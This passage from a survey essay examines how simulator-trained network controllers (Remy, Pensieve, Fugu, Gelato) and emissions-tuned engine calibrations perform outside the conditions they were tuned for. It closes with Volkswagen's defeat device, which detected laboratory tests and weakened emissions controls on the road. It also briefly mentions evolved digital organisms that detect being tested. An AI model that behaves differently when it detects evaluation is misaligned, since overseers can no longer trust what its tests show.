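*The number of senders* forced a compromise. Tables tuned for one or two senders failed badly with 100. They built up very long queues when the buffer was unlimited, and when it was limited they caused so many losses that senders sent more repeats than new data. The table tuned for up to 100 senders came close to the ideal over most of the range but lost throughput when there were only a few senders.

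The cause is that every sender reacts at once. The test link could hold about 190 ordinary-sized packets in transit and about 940 more in its buffer. If two senders each add ten packets to their windows, the queue grows by 20, which is harmless. If 100 senders do the same, they add 1,000 packets and overflow the buffer. A small group should therefore take up spare capacity faster than a large one, but a sender has no direct way to count the others.

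The most surprising result concerned round-trip time. A table tuned at exactly 150 ms worked well from 50 to 250 ms but failed below 50 ms. A table tuned on times between 145 and 155 ms worked from 1 to 300 ms, about as well as one tuned on 50 to 250 ms.

Part of the explanation may be the choice of signals. Winstein and Balakrishnan had given the sender only the ratio of the round-trip time to the shortest one so far, not the time itself, to stop Remy from learning different behaviour for different distances. That restriction favours transfer, but it can't be the whole explanation because the table tuned at exactly 150 ms used the same signals. Perhaps a single exact delay creates regular timing patterns that rules can depend on, and a little variation breaks those patterns, as a random order of food and poison did for the evolved creatures. Sivaraman and colleagues don't test this explanation,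 and they report only one table for each range, so luck in the search may also have played a part.

These results don't show how much scenario variation is enough in general. Varying the round-trip time by about 3 per cent either way produced a table that worked far outside the tuned range, but a two-fold range of link speeds and a small range of sender numbers did not. An engineer can't tell in advance which conditions need only a narrow range, so each one needs its own test outside the tuned range.

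*The layout of the network* mattered less. Sivaraman and colleagues simulated a connection that crossed two bottlenecks, each shared with another connection. On this network, a table tuned on a simplified model with one bottleneck had on average 17 per cent less throughput than a table tuned on the true layout, but 7.2 times as much as Cubic. Some simplification is therefore acceptable, though two bottlenecks in a row are still far simpler than the Internet.

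### Other traffic as an opponent

When Remy tests a table, it normally gives the same table to every simulated sender. This is a form of self-play, in which a system trains against copies of itself, and it produces senders that cooperate well with one another. On a real network, they would share links with computers running ordinary TCP, which keeps sending faster until the buffer overflows. A sender that slows down to keep the queue short leaves more room for TCP to fill.

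Sivaraman and colleagues tuned one table only against copies of itself. They tuned a second table with a rival present half the time, and that rival was similar to NewReno, an older hand-designed version of TCP. They then tested each table on a 10 Mbps link shared with either another copy of that table or NewReno.

When competing with NewReno, the table tuned on the mixture had 36 per cent more throughput and 37 per cent less queueing delay than the other table, and it got its fair share of the link. NewReno's delay fell too. But when each table shared the link only with a copy of itself, the table tuned on the mixture had more than twice the other's queueing delay, with no gain in throughput.

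The table tuned on the mixture kept longer queues than the other table when running alone but shorter ones when TCP was present, so the difference was not simply that one table was more aggressive. It performed worse alone because Remy optimised the average over both situations, and the table's rules could not fully distinguish them.

Adding a competing algorithm to the tuning scenarios protected the table against that algorithm, but the test gives little evidence about others. The competitor in the test was close to the one used in tuning, and it did not adapt in response to the table. Results from the 2013 study suggest that outcomes can vary even against the same competitor. Winstein and Balakrishnan tuned a table to tolerate long queues and ran it against Compound, which was then the default version of TCP on Windows. When senders paused for an average of 200 ms between transfers, the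 Remy sender got 2.12 Mbps and Compound got 1.79 Mbps. When the pauses averaged 10 ms, Remy got 2.28 Mbps and Compound got 3.9 Mbps.

Remy can also tune two kinds of sender together. In another 2014 experiment, one kind's score favoured throughput and the other's favoured short delays. After joint tuning, the delay-sensitive sender had less delay and more throughput when the two shared a link. The other sender lost throughput, even on links it shared only with its own kind. Remy tuned both kinds to raise one total score, whereas the target in Larham's proposal is hostile, so the experiment doesn't show how a table would perform against a sender trying to exploit it.

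### A second simulator, and no real network

The researchers tuned the rules in Remy's own simulator but tested them in ns-2, which others had developed independently and much earlier. A rule table that relied on, for example, a fault in Remy's packet timing would probably have lost its advantage in the tests.

On the project's web page, Winstein and Balakrishnan answer "Are you overfitting?" with "Probably not", because they can always generate more random networks. This addresses overfitting to particular examples, but not conditions missing from every generated network. In the 2014 study, both simulators kept the link speed and basic delay constant throughout each run, so the study didn't test how a table would behave on a connection whose speed keeps changing.

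The 2013 study tested this in part with recordings of mobile-phone connections. The table had been tuned for speeds of 10 to 20 Mbps and round-trip times of 100 to 200 ms, but the phone connections' speeds varied between 0 and 50 Mbps, and the simulated round-trip time was 50 ms. On a recorded Verizon connection with four senders, the table had 1.2 times Cubic's throughput, and Cubic's queueing delay was 1.7 times the table's. On a simulated network within the tuned range, with eight senders, those ratios were 1.7 and 3.4. The table's advantage was therefore much smaller on the phone connection, although the different number of senders makes the comparison inexact. A recording also fixes when the network can deliver each packet, so it can't show how a real phone network would respond to the new traffic.

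Winstein and Balakrishnan acknowledge that only a trial on a real network could settle the matter, and neither study included one. Sivaraman and colleagues call their scenarios deliberately simple, and in a talk on the same study they add that a better optimiser might overturn the negative results. A stronger search might, for instance, find rules that work well for both two senders and 100. Later projects moved beyond simulation. *Pantheon* (Yan, Ma and colleagues, 2018) described a shared testing platform and neural networks that researchers could train to perform well over the real Internet. A video-streaming service has since tried a simulator-trained controller on its viewers.

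### Newer schemes outside their training range

*Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control* (Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis, 2025) tested newer schemes by *emulation*. Real networking software exchanged packets between virtual computers on one machine, while other software set the link speed, delay and buffer size. Emulation catches software faults that a simulation can miss, but people still choose the network conditions. The tests took 404 hours and covered 6,270 connections.

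Mazilu and colleagues tested four schemes that use learning and two designed by hand, but not Remy. Three of the four, Orca, Sage and Astraea, use neural networks trained in advance. Orca adjusts Cubic at intervals, Sage was trained on recordings of existing schemes, and Astraea was trained with several senders at once and a reward for sharing fairly. The fourth, PCC Vivace, learns during use by trying small changes in sending speed. The hand-designed schemes were Cubic and BBRv3, a recent version of BBR, which estimates the speed and delay of the path.

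Astraea divided a link almost evenly between two connections while their round-trip times stayed in its training range of 10 to 140 ms. Fairness declined when both round-trip times were 160 to 200 ms. With four connections at 200 ms, the speeds settled quickly, but the first connection left the later ones far less than their share. Astraea could still use the available capacity far outside its training range, so a test that measured only total throughput would not have shown the loss of fairness.

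Even inside the training range, the original Astraea results looked better than this. Mazilu and colleagues found that the configuration files published with Astraea switch on *fair queueing*, which makes the emulated network equipment divide capacity evenly by itself. They suspect, but can't confirm, that fair queueing, rather than Astraea itself, produced some of the fairness in the original tests.

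Sage's results show that success in one setting may not carry over to others. Its developers had trained it to share capacity with Cubic and reported a fair result in one setting, which Mazilu and colleagues reproduced. In their wider tests, a single Cubic connection took most of the capacity from Sage when buffers were the sizes used in training. With a smaller buffer than in training, Sage took more than Cubic, and the results varied greatly between runs. Astraea also lost almost all the capacity to Cubic when buffers were large and round-trip times long, because its reward discouraged delay. The Remy table tuned without TCP had lost capacity to TCP for a similar reason.

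The hardest test for the trained schemes changed the network during a connection. Every ten seconds, the emulator set a new speed between 1 and 100 Mbps and a new round-trip time between 20 and 200 ms. Cubic did best, with BBRv3 close behind. Astraea achieved less than half the possible throughput, and Sage did worst.

Mazilu and colleagues trace part of the problem to how Orca and Astraea detect congestion. Both compare the current round-trip time with the shortest one so far. If the path itself becomes longer, they treat the extra delay as a queue and slow down, even though there is spare capacity. Astraea's training never changed the network's speed or delay within a run. Remy uses the same comparison as one of its four signals, and the networks in its tuning also kept a constant basic delay, so a Remy table might well respond to a longer path in the same way.

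The hand-designed schemes also had weaknesses. In another test, the emulator dropped up to 5 per cent of packets at random, as a poor wireless link might. Cubic slowed down severely because it treats every loss as congestion, and BBRv3 did too once losses passed the 2 per cent limit built into its rules. The three trained schemes tolerated the losses. A designer's assumptions can therefore fail outside their range, as an optimiser's can, though BBRv3's loss limit is easier to find in its design than a similar dependence in a neural network.

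This comparison can't isolate the effect of training variety, because the schemes also differ in their rewards, inputs and software. It supports the 2014 finding that conditions need to be tested separately. Mazilu and colleagues also describe a possible way to improve transfer. Jury, a successor to Astraea, removes speed from the neural network's inputs and leaves the final adjustment to a separate formula. Its developers report fair sharing far beyond the training range, but Mazilu and colleagues could not check this because Jury's code was not public.

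### Tables, neural networks and written code

*Generalization in Learned Congestion Control*, a student project by Nguyen, Grant and Abraham for a Stanford course in early 2026, compared three ways to represent the rules: a Remy table, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, and a short program. In the third approach, which the students call AlphaCC, a language model repeatedly rewrote the program and kept versions that scored better. Others have applied this method to many kinds of algorithm. All three had the same kinds of action available and the same information, apart from small differences in the signals. The students tested them in Remy's simulator at 99 link speeds from 1 to 1,000 Mbps.

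At 15 Mbps, the speed used for tuning, the Remy table did best. The neural network came close and seemed to transfer slightly better to nearby speeds. The written programs did worse at 15 Mbps but much better on fast links. From 39 to 1,000 Mbps, the one that transferred best kept its ratio of throughput to delay between about 72 and 86 per cent of the ideal, while a Remy table, apparently the one tuned only at 15 Mbps, fell to about 27 per cent.

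The programs may have transferred better because they contain formulas. All eight final programs estimated how many packets the path could hold, then changed the window in proportion to the square root of that number, so they made larger changes on faster links. Each rule in a Remy table has fixed numbers, so on a link much faster than those it was tuned for, the table still uses numbers chosen for slower links. The students inspected the programs only after the experiment, and they caution that the language model may have repeated ideas from existing schemes.

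The programs also had more varied training. The students scored them at six speeds between about 5 and 47 Mbps, after tuning at 15 Mbps alone had not improved on any of the starting programs. A fair test of the formulas would compare them with a Remy table tuned on the same six speeds. The paper is also inconsistent about which method had the better average over all speeds, so that ranking deserves little weight.

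The study by Nguyen and colleagues also has limits common in student work. They trained only one table and one neural network for each condition, lacked the computing time to fully optimise the Remy tables, and used no second simulator for the final tests. They suggest that poor transfer may be a fundamental problem with learning in advance and that schemes may need to learn during use, but the earlier evidence doesn't favour that conclusion. A Remy table fixed in advance covered a thousand-fold range of link speeds, while Vivace, which learns during use, performed much worse than Cubic when speed and delay kept changing.

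## Video streaming: a simulator-trained controller in a randomised trial

Neither Remy study included a trial on a real network, but Keith Winstein, one of Remy's designers, later helped run one on a related problem, how an Internet video player should choose its picture quality. Researchers at MIT had used a simulator to train a neural network called Pensieve to make this choice. The trial used real viewers to compare Pensieve with several other schemes, including a simple hand-written rule.

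### Choosing the next chunk

A streaming service cuts each video into *chunks* a few seconds long and stores every chunk in several versions, from small and blurred to large and sharp. The player downloads chunks ahead of time into a buffer. Before each download, an *adaptive bitrate* algorithm picks the version. If the buffer holds $b_t$ seconds of video, the chosen chunk has size $s_t$ and plays for $L$ seconds, and the connection delivers data at speed $c_t$, the buffer afterwards holds

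$$b_{t+1} = \max\left(0,\; b_t - \frac{s_t}{c_t}\right) + L.$$

If the download time $s_t/c_t$ is longer than $b_t$, the video stalls for the difference. Suppose the buffer holds 8 seconds and the connection runs at 2 Mbps. A four-second chunk encoded at 1.2 Mbps arrives in 2.4 seconds and leaves 9.6 seconds in the buffer. The same chunk at 4.3 Mbps takes 8.6 seconds, so the video stalls for 0.6 seconds and only 4 seconds remain for the next download. The controller has to choose between these versions without knowing $c_t$ in advance.

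The *buffer-based* rule, which Te-Yuan Huang and colleagues published in 2014, chooses video quality based on how much video is in the buffer, without forecasting download speed. In one common setting, it picks the lowest quality when the buffer holds less than 5 seconds, the highest when it holds more than 15, and an intermediate quality otherwise. Those two thresholds are its design parameters. MPC (model predictive control), a more elaborate hand-designed controller, forecasts the speed from the last five downloads and plans the quality of the next few chunks. RobustMPC does the same with a more cautious forecast.

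### Pensieve in the simulator

Mao, Netravali and Alizadeh (2017), in *Neural Adaptive Video Streaming with Pensieve*, argued that fixed rules need a lot of tuning and still fail on some networks. Their neural network receives the speeds and download times of the last eight chunks, the buffer level, the sizes of the next chunk's versions, the last choice and the number of chunks left. It outputs a probability for each version. Reinforcement learning adjusted the network to raise a score for *quality of experience*,

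$$\sum_n q(R_n) \;-\; \mu \sum_n T_n \;-\; \sum_n \left| q(R_{n+1}) - q(R_n) \right|,$$

where $R_n$ is the bitrate of chunk $n$, $q$ is its value to the viewer and $T_n$ is the time stalled. The last term penalises jumps in quality. In the simplest version, $q$ is the bitrate in Mbps and $\mu$ is 4.3, so one second of stalling cancels the value of a chunk at the highest quality.

The simulator applied the buffer equation above and took $c_t$ from recordings, or *traces*, of American broadband and of Norwegian 3G phones on buses and trains. It could simulate 100 hours of playback in 10 minutes. Mao and colleagues left out traces that averaged 6 Mbps or more, where the choice of bitrate is often trivial, and those that ever dropped to 0.2 Mbps or less.

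On held-out traces from the same two collections, Pensieve's average score was 12 to 25 per cent higher than the best earlier scheme's. RobustMPC came closest. To test transfer, Mao and colleagues also trained a version only on artificial traces. It still beat RobustMPC on the real traces and scored within 11 per cent of the version trained on real ones. On three live connections (a mobile network, a coffee shop's Wi-Fi and a link from Shanghai to Boston), Pensieve beat RobustMPC and BOLA, another hand-designed scheme.

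These checks are thorough compared with those in the earlier cases, but nearly all the evidence came from replayed traces, and the live test was very short.

### The Puffer trial

Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2020, *Learning in situ*) built Puffer, a free website that streams American television channels live. Puffer randomly assigned each viewing session to a scheme, and viewers did not know which one. Between January 2019 and February 2020 it streamed 38.6 years of video to 63,508 users. The main comparison used about eight months of that period and 13.1 *stream-years*, the total viewing time across all streams.

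| Scheme | Time stalled | Picture quality (dB) | Variation in quality (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer rule | 0.19% | 16.56 | 1.11 |
| MPC | 0.22% | 16.61 | 0.79 |
| RobustMPC | 0.12% | 16.01 | 0.98 |
| Pensieve | 0.17% | 16.26 | 1.05 |
| Fugu | 0.13% | 16.64 | 0.74 |

Yan and colleagues measured picture quality by SSIM, which scores how closely the compressed picture resembles the original. Pensieve stalled slightly less than the buffer rule, but the difference was within the margin of error, and its picture quality was 0.3 dB lower. MPC and RobustMPC were each better than the rule on one measure and worse on the other. Only Fugu, which Yan and colleagues designed themselves, beat the rule on both.

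Yan and colleagues attribute much of the disappointing result to the traces. The spread of speeds in the broadband traces differed markedly from that of Puffer's connections. Traces also omit changes in round-trip time and the reactions of other traffic.

Only 4 per cent of streams stalled at all, and slow connections accounted for 83 per cent of stalls but only 14 per cent of viewing time. A training set can therefore closely resemble the typical connection and still contain few of the conditions that cause most stalls. Mao and colleagues excluded traces with very low speeds, which may have removed some of those conditions from Pensieve's training.

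### How much viewing a comparison needs

When stalls are this rare, a few unlucky viewers can change a scheme's average. Yan and colleagues estimated that it takes about two stream-years of data to reliably distinguish two schemes whose true performance differs by 15 per cent. Even with at least 2.5 stream-years for each scheme, the margin of error on the stall rate was between 13 and 21 per cent.

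Detecting a smaller difference, of 5 per cent, would take about nine times as much viewing, or 18 stream-years, because random error usually shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Few academic groups could collect that much data. The earlier papers had claimed gains of between 3 and 25 per cent, some based on real-world tests that lasted hours or days.

Pensieve's live test played a 193-second video ten times per scheme on each of three connections, or about an hour and a half per scheme. That is enough to show how the schemes performed on those connections at the time, but it provides almost no evidence about viewers in general. The estimate does not undermine Pensieve's simulation results in the same way, because a simulator can run every scheme on identical traces, so no scheme gets better connections by chance. But the traces may not represent real connections, and running more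 of them would not fix that.

The gain was also smaller in a much larger test, in which Pensieve's designers tried a similar scheme on 30 million streams at Facebook. The 2019 version of *Learning in situ* (Yan, Ayers and colleagues) reports that the scheme raised the bitrate by 1.6 per cent. The 2020 version adds that any change in stalling was too small to distinguish from noise.

### Learning a prediction instead of a decision

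Fugu keeps MPC's hand-designed planning and replaces only its speed forecast. A neural network estimates how long a chunk of a given size will take to arrive, using the sizes and download times of the last eight chunks and measurements from the server's congestion control. The network gives a probability for each of 21 ranges of download time, so the planner can allow for a small risk of a very slow download. The planner then chooses the versions of the next five chunks that give the best expected quality after penalties for stalls and jumps in quality.

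This division makes training much easier. Each completed download provides the correct value for a prediction made seconds earlier, so the network can be trained on ordinary records of past viewing. Pensieve has to learn which choices led to better or worse scores later on, so it needs a training environment that responds to its choices. Live viewers could provide one, but the results would be so noisy that learning would be extremely slow.

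Yan and colleagues trained Fugu on data from Puffer itself, which they call learning *in situ*. They also trained a version in emulation, on the broadband traces, and tested it on real viewers. This version did far worse than every other scheme in the trial. Both versions had the same planner and the same kind of network, so this is the clearest evidence in the study that the training data caused the failure. It also shows that a good hand-designed planner cannot make up for bad forecasts.

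Fugu had to be trained on data from the setting where it would be used. Yan and colleagues retrained it every day on recent data, but versions up to 11 months old did just as well.

Fugu's success is limited evidence of transfer, because Yan and colleagues trained and tested it on the same service. They describe their approach as a way "to cheat", and they don't know whether a Fugu trained on Puffer's single university server would work elsewhere. Training on deployment data avoids the need for transfer, but it is only an option if the service already has viewers and some bad sessions are acceptable while it collects the data.

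### Was the trial fair to Pensieve?

Puffer arguably used Pensieve outside its intended setting. Most of the 2017 tests used a single recorded video and a buffer of up to 60 seconds, whereas Puffer showed live television with a 15-second buffer. Pensieve also aimed for a high bitrate, while the other schemes aimed for a high SSIM and received the SSIM of every available version as input.

To train Pensieve well, Yan and colleagues asked its designers for advice, trained six models with different settings and chose the one that did best in a few manual tests. The mismatch in objectives does not fully explain the result, because the buffer rule delivered both a higher average bitrate and a better picture than Pensieve. Pensieve stalled slightly less, but with the stall penalty from the 2017 paper, that advantage would be worth only about 2 kbps of bitrate.

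Yan and colleagues also retrained Pensieve on traces from Puffer and ran it for a month alongside the original. The retrained version did better but remained significantly worse than the buffer rule and Fugu. Representative traces were therefore not enough on their own, although this was only one attempt and it left Pensieve's objective and inputs unchanged. The researchers accept that Pensieve might still be useful for recorded videos on a familiar set of networks.

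### Correcting the simulator

Part of the remaining problem is how simulators use traces. A connection takes time to reach full speed, so a small chunk often downloads at a lower speed than a large one would on the same line. The recorded speed therefore depends on the algorithm that chose the chunks. Mao and colleagues knew of a related effect after pauses between downloads and avoided it by changing a setting on their server.

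*CausalSim* (Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues, 2022) corrected for this bias using the fact that Puffer assigned viewers to algorithms at random, so the underlying connections should have been equally good in every group. The program estimates a hidden condition for each download, such as the capacity of the line, and adjusts the estimates until a second neural network cannot predict from them which algorithm was running. It then predicts how a different chunk would have downloaded over the same line.

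Alomar and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation in the corrected simulator to tune BOLA's two design parameters. An ordinary trace simulator predicted that tuned BOLA would stall 34 per cent more than the buffer rule, while the corrected one predicted that the buffer rule would stall 58 per cent more than tuned BOLA. For real viewers with slow connections, the buffer rule stalled 43 per cent more. The gain was therefore smaller than the corrected simulator predicted, but the ordinary simulator was wrong about which would stall more. Only one tuned version was deployed, so the result doesn't show how often such predictions are right.

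### A simulator-trained network that beat the rule

The strongest evidence against general pessimism about simulators also comes from Puffer. Patel, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Plume*, trained a neural network called Gelato by reinforcement learning in a simulator and ran it on Puffer for a year. The comparison covered 58.9 stream-years across all schemes. Gelato stalled 81 per cent less than the buffer rule and 78 per cent less than an early version of Fugu, with better picture quality than either.

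Patel and colleagues trained it differently from Pensieve. They used 40,000 traces from Puffer, made SSIM the objective, and gave the network the sizes and SSIM of the next five chunks. Their program, Plume, also sorted the traces into groups by features such as speed and sampled each group equally often, so that easy connections no longer dominated training and rare slow ones appeared more often.

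In the same trial, Gelato stalled about 55 per cent less with this rebalancing than without it, and picture quality was almost the same. But even without rebalancing, Gelato stalled less than half as much as the buffer rule, judging by the reductions that Patel and colleagues report. Much of the improvement over Pensieve must therefore have come from the other changes, which supports the objection that Pensieve had the wrong objective and inputs for Puffer. Nobody has tested those changes one at a time on real viewers.

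The traces dated from April and May 2021 and the trial began in October 2022, so the gain transferred across time. The trial did not test whether the gain would transfer to a different service. Patel and colleagues say that Plume changes only which traces the simulator plays, so it does not correct errors in how the simulator plays them.

Rebalancing also works only with conditions that someone has recorded. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (2026) describes a search that creates new conditions by varying the bandwidth in Pensieve's simulator to find sequences that Pensieve handles badly.

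### New kinds of network

In *ReForge*, He and Liu (2026) measured what happens when network conditions change. They trained Pensieve and two newer neural networks on five collections of traces, and all three scored almost the same on held-out traces from those collections. He and Liu then tested all three in simulation on four other collections. The table shows average quality of experience, where higher is better.

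| Traces | Pensieve | Buffer rule | RobustMPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five training collections | 1.58 | 1.12 | 1.37 |
| 4G | 2.29 | 2.26 | 2.77 |
| 5G | 1.18 | 3.67 | 3.81 |
| Wi-Fi | 1.77 | 1.33 | 2.16 |
| Norwegian 3G | −0.47 | −0.42 | −0.59 |

Pensieve performed much better than the buffer rule on traces like those it was trained on, and it still led on Wi-Fi. Its lead disappeared on 4G, and on 5G it performed much worse than the buffer rule. Testing on held-out traces similar to the training traces did not reveal these problems.

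He and Liu's remedy keeps five existing controllers unchanged and adds a short list of rules for choosing among them based on recent speeds and the buffer level. When a new kind of network appears, a language model rewrites the rules. The system adopts the new rules only if, in a simulated replay, they raise the average over all the networks served so far and lower the result on any one of them by no more than 0.01. After all four new networks had arrived, the average over the nine collections had risen from 1.43 to 1.79, compared with 1.66 for RobustMPC alone.

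The original rules, written before any of the new networks were introduced, had done worse than RobustMPC. The improvement came from adding each new network to the scenario set, using 16 recorded sessions from each, so it doesn't show that the rules would work on a network outside that set. The revised rules still beat the best single controller in a small test with a real video player. However, most of the evidence comes from a simulator that replays recorded speeds regardless of chunk size, the same simplification that made the ordinary simulator give misleading results for BOLA.

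## Car engines calibrated to a published emissions test

A car maker sets most of an engine's parameters before it sells the car, whereas a streaming service can collect new data and retrain its controller when viewers' connections change. The car maker also knows in advance which test the parameters have to pass. For many years, the European Union's test was a single published sequence of speeds that a car followed in a laboratory, so engineers could tune an engine on the exact sequence used to approve it. Fuel records from millions of cars now show how much of the improvement carried over to road driving.

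### Filling in the maps

A modern engine's computer looks up its settings in tables called *maps*. Each map divides the engine's working conditions into cells by rotation speed and torque (turning force), and stores one value per cell. One map might hold the fuel injection timing and another the amount of air. *Calibration* means choosing these values.

Burggraf, Joswig and colleagues (2018), in *Semi-automatically optimized calibration of internal combustion engines*, applied the procedure to a simulated diesel engine. It had eight adjustable quantities, each with a map of 16 by 16 cells, so there were about 2,000 values to choose.

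Testing every combination of settings on a bench would take far too long, so engineers usually measure a sample, fit a statistical model to it, such as a neural network or a set of simple local formulas, and use an optimiser to search the model. Burggraf and colleagues' program picked most of its settings directly from the measurements, and took more measurements where the engine's response was hard to predict. *Automated and Risk-Aware Engine Control Calibration Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization* (2025) describes a Bayesian method that uses the model's uncertainty to avoid settings that might make combustion unstable. On a simulated engine, the method found the best settings in 64.4 seconds.

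Slightly simplified, the optimiser's task is

$$\min_M \sum_c \Phi_c \, \text{fuel}(M_c) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_c \omega_c \, e_p(M_c) \le E_p \;\text{ for each pollutant } p.$$

Here $M_c$ is the group of settings for cell $c$, $e_p$ is the rate at which the engine emits pollutant $p$ with those settings, and $E_p$ is the limit on that pollutant for the whole test. The weight $\omega_c$ is the time the test spends in the cell, and $\Phi_c$ sets how much fuel use there matters. Another rule keeps the settings of neighbouring cells similar, because sudden jumps can damage the engine.

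If the test never enters a cell, $\omega_c$ is zero, so emissions there don't count towards the limit. Fuel still counts, because Burggraf and colleagues rewarded low consumption in every cell. Suppose one setting for an untested cell burns 5.0 kg of fuel an hour and emits 10 g of nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs and help to form smog. Another burns 4.6 kg and emits 400 g. The optimiser chooses the second unless the rule about neighbouring cells prevents it.

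### What the old test left out

The New European Driving Cycle (NEDC) lasted just under 20 minutes. The car drove a short town pattern four times on rollers, then a faster section that peaked at 120 km/h. Acceleration was gentle, with 26 seconds allowed to reach 50 km/h, so the engine ran mostly at low torque. The test included no steep hills, heavy trailers or fast motorway driving.

Burggraf and colleagues calibrated their engine once for the NEDC, which covered only a fraction of the engine's operating range, and once for a more varied speed trace called RANDOM, which covered more than half. With each calibration, emissions were 20 to 100 times higher in the part of the range that the cycle didn't cover. With the RANDOM calibration, the engine emitted less nitrogen oxide over most of the range but used 10 to 15 per cent more fuel. A manufacturer that tuned for a wider range than the test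 required would therefore sell a less fuel-efficient car.

The NEDC calibration met their Euro 5 emission limits on the NEDC, but when they tested it on RANDOM, it met only the older, looser Euro 4 limits. This failure is much milder than the factor of 20 to 100 suggests, presumably because the engine spends little time in the dirtiest cells on RANDOM. It would spend more time there if the driver often towed a caravan uphill. All these results come from a simulated engine, so they demonstrate the mechanism but don't show how far manufacturers relied on it.

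### From the laboratory to the road

Nearly all the carbon in a car's fuel becomes carbon dioxide (CO₂), so researchers can calculate a car's CO₂ emissions on the road from its fuel records. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, has compared these records with official figures for cars built since 2001. The *gap* is the difference between the real and official values, divided by the official value.

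Tietge, Díaz and colleagues (2019), in *From Laboratory to Road*, combined records of about 1.3 million cars from eight countries. The official average for new cars fell from 170 g of CO₂ per kilometre in 2001 to 119 g in 2017, a drop of 30 per cent. Over the same period, the gap between official and real-world emissions grew from about 8 to 39 per cent. Applying those gaps to the official averages gives real emissions of roughly 184 g in 2001 and 165 g in 2017, a drop of only 10 per cent.

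The EU set binding CO₂ targets for manufacturers in 2009, and ICCT (2016) reports that the gap between official and real-world CO₂ emissions more than doubled between then and 2015. This looks like Goodhart's law, but the targets can't be the only cause, because the gap had already begun to grow faster after 2007.

The first figures came largely from company fleets and from drivers who chose to record their fuel use, so they might not represent all cars. Since 2021, new cars in the EU have had to carry meters that record fuel use and distance. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) analysed the meter data from nearly 8 million cars. By then, the Worldwide harmonized Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP) had replaced the NEDC. The table combines these results with earlier ones, including those in ICCT (2024). Plug-in hybrids, which have an engine and a battery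 that owners can charge from the mains, appear separately in the meter data.

| Year of car | Official test | Road data | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | NEDC | Drivers, fleets and magazines in eight countries | 8% | Tietge and colleagues |
| 2017 | NEDC | The same | 39% | Tietge and colleagues |
| 2018 | NEDC | German drivers' records | 33% | ICCT |
| 2018 | WLTP | German drivers' records | 8% | ICCT |
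| 2022 | WLTP | German drivers' records | 14% | ICCT |
| 2021 | WLTP | On-board meters | 18% | Díaz and colleagues |
| 2023 | WLTP | On-board meters | 19% | Díaz and colleagues |
| 2021, plug-in hybrids | WLTP | On-board meters | 265% | Díaz and colleagues |
| 2023, plug-in hybrids | WLTP | On-board meters | 401% | Díaz and colleagues |

With revised methods, Díaz and colleagues now put the gap in the German drivers' records at 11 to 12 per cent for 2021 to 2023, well below the 18 or 19 per cent from the meters. The German records come mostly from private cars, and Tietge and colleagues had already found a larger gap for company cars, so the voluntary records probably understated the problem.

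The European Commission's first release of meter data gave higher figures. For cars registered in 2021, Agence Europe's *CO2 emissions from cars around 20% higher in real-life conditions* reports a gap of 23.7 per cent for petrol and 18.1 per cent for diesel. That release covered 617,194 cars, according to CarExpert's *The green tech that's more than three times dirtier*. Díaz and colleagues found a gap of about 18 per cent for both fuels, using data on several million cars from the same year. Early samples can be misleading because data from some kinds of car arrive sooner than data from others. The 2023 figures have the same weakness, since they cover only 13 per cent of that year's new cars.

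The difference between laboratory and road was far larger for nitrogen oxides. According to an article from the University of Michigan, the British, German and French governments tested almost 150 diesel models on the road after the Volkswagen scandal. About 90 per cent exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory, and average emissions were more than six times the standard.

### Calibration, preparation and use

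A car may perform differently on the road than in the test because the manufacturer calibrated the engine for the tested conditions, because it prepared the test car favourably, or because people drive in ways the test doesn't represent.

Calibration probably matters more for nitrogen oxides than for CO₂. Drivers pay for fuel, so manufacturers have a reason to save it even in conditions the test doesn't cover. Drivers don't notice nitrogen oxides, and reducing them can increase fuel use or hurt performance. A calibration that meets the limit in the laboratory and saves fuel elsewhere would produce the pattern governments found, a moderate gap between laboratory and road emissions for CO₂ and a much larger one for nitrogen oxides. The road tests can't show how much of the excess came from ordinary calibration and how much from software that deliberately weakened the emissions controls.

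Manufacturers can prepare a car favourably for the test without changing its engine. Low-resistance tyres and a fully charged battery will reduce the fuel it uses on the rollers. The UK's Committee on Climate Change, which advises the government, said that manufacturers mostly ran the NEDC test themselves and that nobody officially re-checked the results on the road. In *Mind the Gap!*, the campaign group Transport & Environment accused manufacturers of manipulating the test. *Fuel consumption and CO2 emissions from passenger cars in Europe* (2017), a review of the evidence, puts the contribution of the margins allowed by the procedure at 10 to 20 per cent.

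The gap also depends heavily on driving conditions. The review estimates that it averaged about 40 per cent in 2015 but could range from 19 to 60 per cent depending on traffic. The NEDC also left out wind, rain and hills, which all raise fuel use.

Such differences explain why a gap exists, but they don't as easily explain why it grew nearly fivefold. Tietge and colleagues cite an earlier finding in the same series that the gap often rose sharply when a manufacturer redesigned a model. If worse traffic or faster driving were the main cause, the gap should also have grown for models that weren't redesigned. But a redesign brings new calibration, new fuel-saving parts and a newly prepared test car at once, so the jumps don't show which mattered most.

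The change of test gives a more direct comparison. Among German cars registered in 2018, the gap was 33 per cent for those with NEDC figures and 8 per cent for those with WLTP figures. Drivers can't have changed much within a year, so most of the NEDC gap must have come from the test and how manufacturers used it. The WLTP has both a more demanding speed trace and stricter preparation rules, so this comparison can't separate their effects either.

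Díaz and colleagues attribute most of the gap between official and actual emissions in plug-in hybrids to the official figure's assumption that owners drive a large share of the distance on electricity. If the assumed share is $u$, and the car emits $C$ grams per kilometre when running on its engine alone, the official figure is $(1-u)C$. With $C = 150$ and $u = 0.8$, that is 30 g/km. If owners drive only 20 per cent of the distance on electricity, the car emits 120 g/km, 300 per cent more than the official figure, even if its engine is as efficient as the test indicated.

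The percentages look extreme partly because the official figures are small. electrive's *ICCT study finds high CO₂ emissions from modern plug-in hybrids* (2026) gives the average gap as 99 g of CO₂ per kilometre. If each car is driven 240,000 km over its life, the roughly 840,000 plug-in hybrids registered in Europe each year would emit about 20 million tonnes more CO₂ than their official figures imply.

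### Where tuning ends and deception begins

In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that could cheat emissions tests. The software checked for signs of a laboratory test, such as a steering wheel that stayed still while the wheels were turning. It applied the full emissions controls when it detected a test and weakened them on the road. Ofria's digital organisms also detected when they were being tested, but in Volkswagen's case people had intended it.

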